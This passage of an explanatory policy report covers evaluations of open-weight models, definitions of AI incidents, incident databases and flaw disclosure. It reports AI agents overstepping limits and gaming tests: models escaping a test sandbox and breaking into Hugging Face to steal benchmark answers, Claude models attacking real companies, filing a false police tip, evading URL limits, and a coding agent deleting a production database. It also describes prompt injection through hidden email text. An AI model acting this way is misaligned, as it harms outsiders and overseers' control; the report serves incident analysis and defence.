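The two weeks of extra work on safeguards seem to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts, and the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to trust because anyone can download the model and check.

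### How the estimates of the gap compare

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a separate estimate for two of the same models. The institute gave each model 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results. It also used "The Last Ones". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives an estimate for GLM-5.3 based on an index of cyber capabilities.

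| Model | Source | What the estimate covers | Closest earlier model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short security tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short security tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
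| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cybersecurity | – | 6–7 |

The two governments agree closely where they measured the same thing. Both rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, although they used different tasks. They disagree more about V4 Pro, mostly because the two institutes counted different things. The "eight months" figure is not a measure of hacking ability.

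The gap tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI treats its simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. Lower prices help offset the gap, since an attacker with a cheaper model could afford many more attempts. At list prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

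Barry's index is a different measure, so the table does not show that the gap grew between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier. UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. The estimates all imply that network defenders have less than a year between the first appearance of a new hacking ability in a closed model and its arrival in one that anybody can run without safeguards.

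### From a bad result to "unsafe to use"

Suppose the chain of appliance shops wants to run its refund agent on GLM-5.2, hosted on its own servers, because the model is cheap. A manager has read that the model is months behind, helps hackers and comes from China. These reports measure four different qualities, which matter to different people.

| Quality | Evidence | Who is harmed if the result is bad |
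|---|---|---|
| Capability | GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 overall | The chain, if the agent makes mistakes |
| Resistance to misuse | GLM-5.2 built attacks when asked without an openly bad purpose | Victims of whoever asks |
| Security | No public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2 | The chain and its customers |
| Political content | Kimi K2 Thinking repeated party talking points, mainly in Chinese; CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has no such test | People who rely on the answers |

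The chain should care most about security, because a fraudster could hide instructions in an email to the agent. GLM-5.2 did fairly well on security, though an American closed model would probably be safer. A model six months behind could also be good enough for the chain if it passes the chain's own tests on refunds.

GLM-5.2 will build attacks when asked, which is a serious problem for the public but hardly affects the chain, whose customers are asking for refunds. The chain would not protect anyone by choosing another model, since criminals can download GLM-5.2 anyway. Political content would matter very little in handling dishwasher returns, though it would matter a great deal in a Chinese-language history tutor.

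Capability can count for or against a model. A model that is better at hacking is more dangerous if misused, but also more useful to a company looking for vulnerabilities in its own software. A model could be both too far behind to be worth using and too powerful to release, but each objection needs its own evidence.

The reports also leave out some risks that a buyer might expect them to cover. A buyer that used Z.ai's online service instead of its own servers would send customers' data to Z.ai, and testing the downloaded weights cannot show what happens to that data. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes no search for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal, so the lack of a finding is no reassurance that the model has none.

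### Why the public reports focus on Chinese models

NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but no comparable report on an American model since the joint test of o1 in 2024. The newer reports use American models mainly as the standard for comparison. Critics can fairly object that this makes Chinese models look uniquely risky, when the public has less government evidence about other models. The pattern continued after a reported halt to public reports in June 2026.

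The government has reasons for this focus. The center's mission at NIST includes assessing adversaries' systems and how widely people adopt them. (A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.) If the center privately reports a fault in a closed model, the developer can fix it or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so a public warning is more useful for open-weight models. Independent tests are also a valuable check on developers' claims, such as DeepSeek's figure of two months.

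These reasons justify testing Chinese models and, to some extent, publishing the results. They do less to justify publishing so little about American models, because a hospital or bank choosing between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would also benefit from an independent report. However, some developers might share less if they expected a published report to be unflattering.

The comparisons also don't separate nationality from openness. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of Chinese open-weight models as a person would run them at home, with no added filters. It tested American closed models with the filters their developers provide. This realistically compares what people can get, but it can't show whether Chinese developers are more careless than American developers who release weights. CAISI included gpt-oss in its capability tests in 2025, and adding a current American open-weight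 model to the safeguard tests would help answer that question.

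## What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or gets past a control placed on it. American institutions use several more precise definitions, and many events count as incidents under some but not others. This became a practical problem on October 9, 2026, when the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement, which does not define "incident", so a company that wanted to comply would have to choose a definition.

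### Flaw, hazard, near-miss and incident

Suppose the appliance chain's refund agent reads customers' emails and cannot reliably tell a customer's words from its owner's instructions. A fraudster sends an email with a hidden line of white text on a white background telling the agent to refund $900 to a certain card.

- A flaw is a property of a system that could lead to harm or a security breach, whether or not it has yet done so. The agent's habit of obeying text in emails is a flaw, and was one before the fraudster wrote.
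- A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. The chain created one when it let this agent pay refunds without a person's approval. The same flaw would hardly matter in an agent that could only look up opening hours.
- A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent orders the payment, and the bank's fraud check blocks it.
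- An incident is the event itself: the bank lets the payment through and the chain loses $900.

An event can count as an incident even if the model has no flaw. Customers lost money when someone at the chain loaded last year's returns policy, even though the agent applied that policy correctly.

Whether an event is a near-miss or an incident also depends on the definition. The blocked payment would probably count as an incident under the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, because imminent danger to a system is enough.

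### Four definitions

The OECD's definition is based on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
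- harm to property, communities or the environment

Under the notes to the OECD's definition of an AI incident, harm to health includes harm to mental health, harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, and use includes misuse. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, including a near-miss, is an "AI hazard". The more severe grades are a "serious" incident, which involves a death or comparable harm, and a "disaster", which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the definitions took over 18 months of deliberation. Governments can still decide which harms to cover.

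The American definition of a cybersecurity incident is older and does not mention AI. It comes from the federal law on information security, and NIST repeats it in SP 800-61r3, its guideline on responding to incidents. An occurrence can qualify without harming anyone. It qualifies if it actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable-use policy.

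NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) contains the newest definition. It introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The event can happen in development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

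California's definition is in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law on developers of the largest models. As passed, the law defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
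- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have taken one of a few listed actions, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

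| Definition | Does it need harm? | Does it need a security breach? | Does it need an uninstructed action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | Yes | No | No |
| Cybersecurity incident (US law, SP 800-61r3) | No | A breach, a violation of law or policy, or an imminent threat of either | No |
| SI control incident | No | No, but the agent must compromise a policy, control or security measure | Yes |
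| California critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Only for the kind involving weights | Not as such, though loss of control and deception will usually involve one |

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases. Claude wrote in the tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

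The site's records show that Claude's false tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, 81 days after the event. Anthropic had told the White House that it discovered this group of events in late September, so most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

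Whether Claude broke its instructions is less clear. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. It had not told Claude to avoid submitting forms.

The tip was one of several such events. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic test model had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not compromised any system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the company's cybersecurity incidents that summer. The Super Intelligence Force called the same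 disclosed actions "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known incident of 2026 began when OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The company had made the models less likely to refuse such work and switched off the filters that normally block it. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary program, or proxy.

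OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 what the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, did next:

1. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get out of the test environment.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.
3. They inferred that Hugging Face, the site that hosts many benchmarks, might have the answers to the test.
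4. They broke into its servers, using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws among other methods, and took test solutions from its production database.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. A week later OpenAI added that the models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The models relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another.

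This disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the tests.

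- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It considered that this might be a real attack, then talked itself out of the idea.
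- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two victims that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth case, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed.

### An injured user

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) is a medical report of an injury linked to a chatbot's advice. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid, started to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not confirm what it had told him.

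### The four cases under each definition

The third case in the table is the refund agent, in the version where the bank lets the $900 through.

| Case | OECD AI incident | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to police | No, but a hazard | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
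| Refund agent obeys hidden instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Man poisoned after a chatbot's advice | Yes, if the advice contributed | No | No | No |

Several of these answers are debatable. The false tip could count as a cybersecurity incident if it violated a law or the website's terms of use, because the second half of that definition is very broad. But people normally apply the definition to events that threaten information systems, and the form worked as its designers intended.

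The tip could count as a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of what such an incident can involve, and a ban on destructive submissions fairly clearly implies a ban on inventing evidence in a murder case. Anthropic could respond that it asked Claude to do things on live web pages and did not forbid forms. It is also unclear whether one tip that went into a spam folder is "significant", because the agencies don't define that word.

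Anthropic's break-ins are harder to classify than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had to defeat a security measure to get online, while Claude used a connection that someone had left open, and its task was to attack whatever held the secret. Anthropic calls these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Whether an event is a control incident does not depend on what the model believed, though Anthropic may be right about the cause. Anthropic never meant to permit attacks on strangers, so Claude broke an implicit limit on the task. CAISI similarly judges cheating on benchmarks by the evaluator's intention rather than the model's.

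California's definition probably covers none of the four. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest, but it injured nobody, and OpenAI's account gives no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception, and it is doubtful that exploiting a flaw in a proxy deceives the developer. Someone could argue that it does, and that such an escape shows a higher catastrophic risk, but a company's lawyers could easily argue the opposite.

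### What each definition leaves out

The OECD's definition makes the classification depend partly on luck. If the spam filter had let the tip through and detectives had questioned an innocent person, the event would have been an incident instead of a hazard, even though Claude would have done the same thing. Harm can also be difficult to trace to its cause. The man with bromide poisoning was certainly harmed, but without his chat history nobody can say how much ChatGPT contributed.

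The cybersecurity definition leaves out most harm that involves no threat to a computer system, such as bad medical advice or unfair loan decisions. This could be a large share of the total. Of 169 incidents that appeared in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% involved no attacker, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026). The figure is only a rough guide, because some unintentional failures threaten information systems and the sample predates modern chatbots and agents. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, and prefers a definition that includes potential harm to people or property.

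Adapting the cybersecurity definition to AI still leaves some incidents out. A playbook from CISA covers events that endanger an AI system, or systems and information connected with it. NIST's Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can have other roles in an attack. When a criminal uses an AI system to write convincing phishing emails, the system is a "deceiver" and not a victim, so the attack falls outside the playbook's definition.

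In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed addressing such gaps with two categories, the playbook's for attacks on AI and another for "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of AI causes harm. Together these would cover the break-in, the refund agent and, unless NIST limited the harms to national security and public safety, the poisoned man. They would not cover the false tip, because nobody attacked Claude and no harm followed. The control incident, which NIST and its partners defined five months later, does cover the false tip.

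NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions as an instructed agent, so they do not regard the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense because the developer may need to change how it trains the model if an agent exceeds its limits without outside prompting, while a hijacked agent is a more familiar security problem that the cybersecurity definition already covers.

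But the distinction depends on knowing the cause. When the chain discovers that $900 is missing, it doesn't yet know whether the agent misread the policy, made up a refund or obeyed a fraudster. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to work out why an AI system went wrong. A company with separate procedures for control incidents and cyberattacks may not know which to start, so it would be safer to treat every unexplained action as a possible case of both. An agent might also obey a hidden instruction and then do something the attacker never asked for, which could be a separate control incident.

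California's definition leaves out nearly everything, largely on purpose, because the law is about catastrophes. But this produces an odd result for the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI called "an unprecedented cyber incident". A state worried about loss of control would presumably want to hear about such an event before anyone gets hurt.

### Broad or narrow

The main argument for a broad definition is that minor events can give warning of serious ones. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests from the same partner, on machines that were online by mistake. The first was in January 2026, the next began in April, and nobody noticed any of them until July. If the testers had logged every unexpected internet connection as a near-miss and followed it up, they might have found the mistake in January and prevented the other three.

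A narrow definition can also affect what a company looks for. Anthropic's reviews in July and August focused on cybersecurity tests. The false tip came from a different kind of test, and the company found it only in late September, after it had started examining other tasks with internet access.

The argument against a broad definition is that it can make the important cases hard to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after finding the January break-in. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review the flagged ones. No one has proposed reporting every sign of internet access to the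 government, but a loose criterion can quickly produce more material than an agency could read.

Broad criteria also admit events of doubtful relevance. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public monitor of incidents and hazards, concerns a laboratory study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations. No real-world harm occurred, according to the entry. Including it is defensible because a model that blackmails people in simulations could plausibly do so elsewhere. But by that standard almost any worrying research result is a hazard, and a count of entries would partly measure the amount of safety research that laboratories publish.

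The definition of a control incident could have the same problem. Some of Anthropic's tools limit the length of the web addresses that Claude can request, to stop it from hiding commands in them. Several Claude models got around the limit with free link-shortening services. They did this without being instructed to, and it defeated a security control, so it counts as a control incident if it was significant. Counting such cases might require a developer to record many harmless shortened links, but leaving them out could cause the developer to miss a model that is learning to treat restrictions as obstacles.

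Grading events by severity is a compromise, and the OECD's scale from hazard to disaster offers a starting point. For control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria for now. Two developers could give the same event different grades, and the one that graded more harshly would appear to have the worse record.

A broad definition seems best for a company's own log, where an extra entry is little trouble, and a narrower one for anything the company must report urgently. The log could record harm, security breaches and uninstructed actions separately, along with what the company knows about the cause. The false tip would then have an entry from the day someone noticed it, even while people disagreed about whether to call it an incident, and an agency could check the entry against its own definition.

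## Incident databases and flaw reports run by research organisations

Companies can learn from incidents in each other's logs only if somebody shares them. Some research organisations collect AI incidents in public databases, mostly from news stories. Others pass confidential reports between companies, or help researchers tell developers about flaws before they cause harm. Almost all of this is voluntary, and separate from any legal duty to notify an agency.

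### From a founder's post to Incident 1469

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved only a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used to test changes. It deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using an access key with very broad permissions. This also deleted the backups on that volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on social media, and technology news sites reported on it.

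The event is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain how editors turn news into an entry. Applied to PocketOS, the steps are roughly these:

1. Save each article as a "report", with its author, date and full text. PocketOS has three, from Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and Cybersecurity News.
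2. Check that there was a specific event, with harm or near harm, and that AI mattered. The test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.
3. Search for an existing entry. A later lawsuit or apology goes under the original incident.
4. Write a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and choose a date, preferably that of the event itself.
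5. Tag the developers (here Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic), the deployers (PocketOS and Crane), the systems and the victims.

The AI Incident Database's editors record public allegations without investigating them, so the title of *Incident 1469* includes "Reportedly". Software then applied a classification by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), coding the harm as caused unintentionally by the AI after deployment, through a "lack of capability or robustness".

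The OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards automates all of this. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that the outage lasted 30 hours, but lists the industry as real estate, probably because the software misread "rental". It also mentions significant data loss but omits Railway's help in recovering the data, which the human editor included.

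Human editors are also better than automatic matching at finding related cases. The AI Incident Database's automatic list of incidents similar to PocketOS includes a security robot that fell into a fountain. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups PocketOS with a Claude Code agent that reportedly deleted another company's database and snapshots, and a Google agent that reportedly erased a user's whole drive while clearing a cache. An engineer could learn from that group, for example, not to give an agent permission to delete backups.

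### Why the counts follow the news

The newest entry on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026 was Incident 1828. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the number of reports behind the entries as of May. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November, more than ten times as many entries. It scans news worldwide and uses a broad definition of a hazard. One entry is a German official's forecast that AI will eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and another is about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts.

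Editors added 109 entries to the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, 148 from May to July, and about 210 more by mid-November. This increase is poor evidence that harm doubled. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) explains that clusters of entries partly reflect what editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and looked for older ones.

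The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = harmful events × share that become public × share of those that editors add

In this invented example, harm falls by a fifth while the number of entries doubles.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share that become public | 2% | 5% |
| Share of those that editors add | 50% | 50% |
| Entries | 100 | 200 |

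A common harm still has more chances to reach the news, but Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent rich countries, famous companies and English-language news, and to miss harm inside private organisations. They also warn against using incident counts to compare companies' safety without knowing how much people use each product.

Entries also vary widely in size. PocketOS is one entry, and so is a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Dutch scandal in which officials, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family, and it has no clear start or end date.

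The number of entries also depends on funding. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and seeks sponsorship from companies that sell AI compliance services. Sponsors would get direct input into the database's development. Sponsorship is a reasonable way to keep a free service running, but these companies benefit when incidents look frequent and alarming.

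### MIT's classifications

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the database's incidents by cause, severity, risk tier under the EU's AI Act, and type of risk. It groups the types of risk into seven broad domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 narrower ones.

MIT classifies about half of the incidents as intentional. In Brennen's sample, which ended in 2021, only 5% involved an attacker. The definitions may differ, but much of the change probably comes from deepfakes. Image, voice and video generators now account for around half of the incidents in MIT's data. The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This does not show that AI became more reliable, because a surge in fraud lowers every other category's share even if the number of failures is rising.

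Only 2% of the incidents happened before deployment. Journalists seldom have access to developers' tests, and the database's editors normally leave out failures that never get beyond testing. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows that tests can harm outsiders, so the 2% figure is probably a poor measure of how much of the risk arises before deployment.

For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified the same ten incidents separately to see how far people agree. The measure for severity was weighted kappa:

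κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The formula squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. The experts scored 0.31 on severity, which means their disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. After the team improved the instructions given to Claude Opus 4.6, the model agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other on all five classifications.

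That is encouraging for the cost of sorting thousands of reports, but the standard for severity is low. The team also tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents it used to write them, which can make a model look better than it is. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

### What a useful report contains

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. CSET has also proposed a common set of components for incident reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances.

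Databases built from news are weakest on technical data. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon compared AI with aviation and cybersecurity and found that AI incident records lack information about system characteristics and rely on second-hand accounts, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a May 2026 workshop. The PocketOS entry is fairly good, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat would want more technical detail.

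| Field | In the PocketOS entry | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Database deleted on April 24 | When someone noticed, and how |
| System | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6, Railway's interface | Exact versions, settings, instructions and permissions |
| Parties | Developers, deployers and victims | Someone who can answer questions |
| Harm | Disruption to PocketOS and its customers | Number of customers, hours lost, data never recovered |
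| Cause | An access key with broad permissions | A log of the agent's steps, and how sure the investigators are |
| Response | Data recovered, safeguards patched | Whether the fix works, and who else has the same problem |

Publishing some of these additions would be risky, because a log could contain customers' data and a description of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. Crane also could not have supplied everything, because Anthropic and Anysphere know things about their products that a customer does not. A good report may therefore need several authors and a restricted section.

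### Confidential sharing

Three American schemes give companies a more private way to share such details.

| Scheme | Who may submit | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation | Approved members, after MITRE removes identifying details |
| Carnegie Mellon's AI Security Incident Response Team | Anyone who finds a security flaw | The affected suppliers first, then usually the public |
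| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members under a sharing agreement |

MITRE, the non-profit that runs several federal research centres, started a confidential scheme for reporting AI incidents in October 2024 with help from more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Organisations that submit an incident can be considered for membership. Outsiders have little evidence of how often companies use the scheme or whether it has prevented any attacks. MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems with case studies.

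Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set up its AI security incident response team in late 2023. The institute already ran the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped researchers and software companies deal with security flaws since 1988. Coordinators tell the affected suppliers privately, give them time to prepare a fix and then publish a warning. In January 2024 the center published a warning about LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips from several manufacturers. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. The researchers who found it would have had a harder time dealing with every chipmaker alone.

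The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the leading AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's slide deck *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects for sharing: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The slides give no examples of what members have exchanged or done as a result. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it warns against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties.

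The warning makes sense, since a company's lawyers might otherwise block all sharing. But competitors have much more reason to share news of a common threat, such as a gang with a new jailbreak, than to share their own embarrassing mistakes. The public also has no say in which facts the group keeps private.

In the clearest example of one developer learning from another's incident, OpenAI's public account of the break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for cases of its own. A confidential message might have had the same effect, but only on companies that received it.

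### How software flaws get their numbers

Cybersecurity reports can identify a flaw by a shared number. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which MITRE runs with federal funding, has listed publicly disclosed flaws. Software companies and other authorised organisations assign the numbers. CVE-2024-3660, for example, is a flaw in some versions of Keras, a popular tool for building AI models. In those versions, opening a malicious model file could run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

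NIST's National Vulnerability Database takes records from CVE and adds details such as a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of weakness and the affected versions. A hospital's security software can compare these records with the programs on the hospital's computers and list the ones to update. Adding the details takes a lot of routine work. NIST fell behind in early 2024, and thousands of flaws went without them for months.

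CVE can handle the Keras flaw because AI tools are also ordinary software. It can sometimes handle attacks on language models too. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the CVE number covers only that way of exploiting Copilot, and language models in general can still confuse data with instructions.

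Many other AI flaws fit badly:

- CVE is for security flaws. A model that gives dangerous medical advice, or rates one group of patients less accurately, may have no security problem at all.
- Software flaws usually belong to particular versions. A developer can change an online model without giving customers a new version number, and the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models.
- A bug in ordinary code often works every time under the right conditions. A jailbreak might work on 30% of attempts, and rewording it could change the figure.
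- A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code. Retraining a model may only make a bad behaviour rarer, so it is unclear when to call the flaw fixed.
- The severity depends heavily on what the system has permission to do, as with the refund agent.

The PocketOS case also fits CVE poorly, because the access key worked and no attacker was involved. Someone might assign a CVE number to Railway's missing safeguards, but Cursor's decision to delete the volume is a different kind of problem. The AI Vulnerability Database, which Paeth and colleagues list as another CVE-inspired project, is one attempt to fill this gap.

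### Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws

In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever could make it reproduce its training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. A researcher with a similar finding may not know whom to tell, whether other developers need to know, or whether the developer will welcome the report or ban them.

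In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It has three parts:

1. Researchers use a standard flaw report, which says which system they tested, how to reproduce the problem, how common it seems and whom it could harm. They also follow rules of conduct, such as protecting other people's data.
2. Developers accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just security ones, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. Such a promise is called a legal safe harbor.
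3. A coordination center passes each report to every developer and other organisation it concerns, since many flaws affect more than one model.

The safe harbor matters because developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. NIST's center has agreements that waive such terms for its testers, but independent researchers usually have no such agreement. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy does not stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account, and it may not cover tests for racial bias.

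One objection is that someone who obtained instructions for a poison could falsely claim to have been looking for flaws. Longpre and colleagues' proposal would protect only people who follow the rules, which excludes anyone who sold or used the instructions. A harder problem is that the developer would normally judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and it might be least generous when a finding was embarrassing. In a related 2024 proposal, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee called for an independent panel to settle disputes over reported flaws. A similar panel could judge researchers' conduct.

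The proposal would not force developers to fix reported flaws. It could also attract many weak reports, especially now that AI can write them. A standard form with steps to reproduce the flaw should help filter these out, because a coordinator can try the steps before contacting several companies.

### The comparison with aviation

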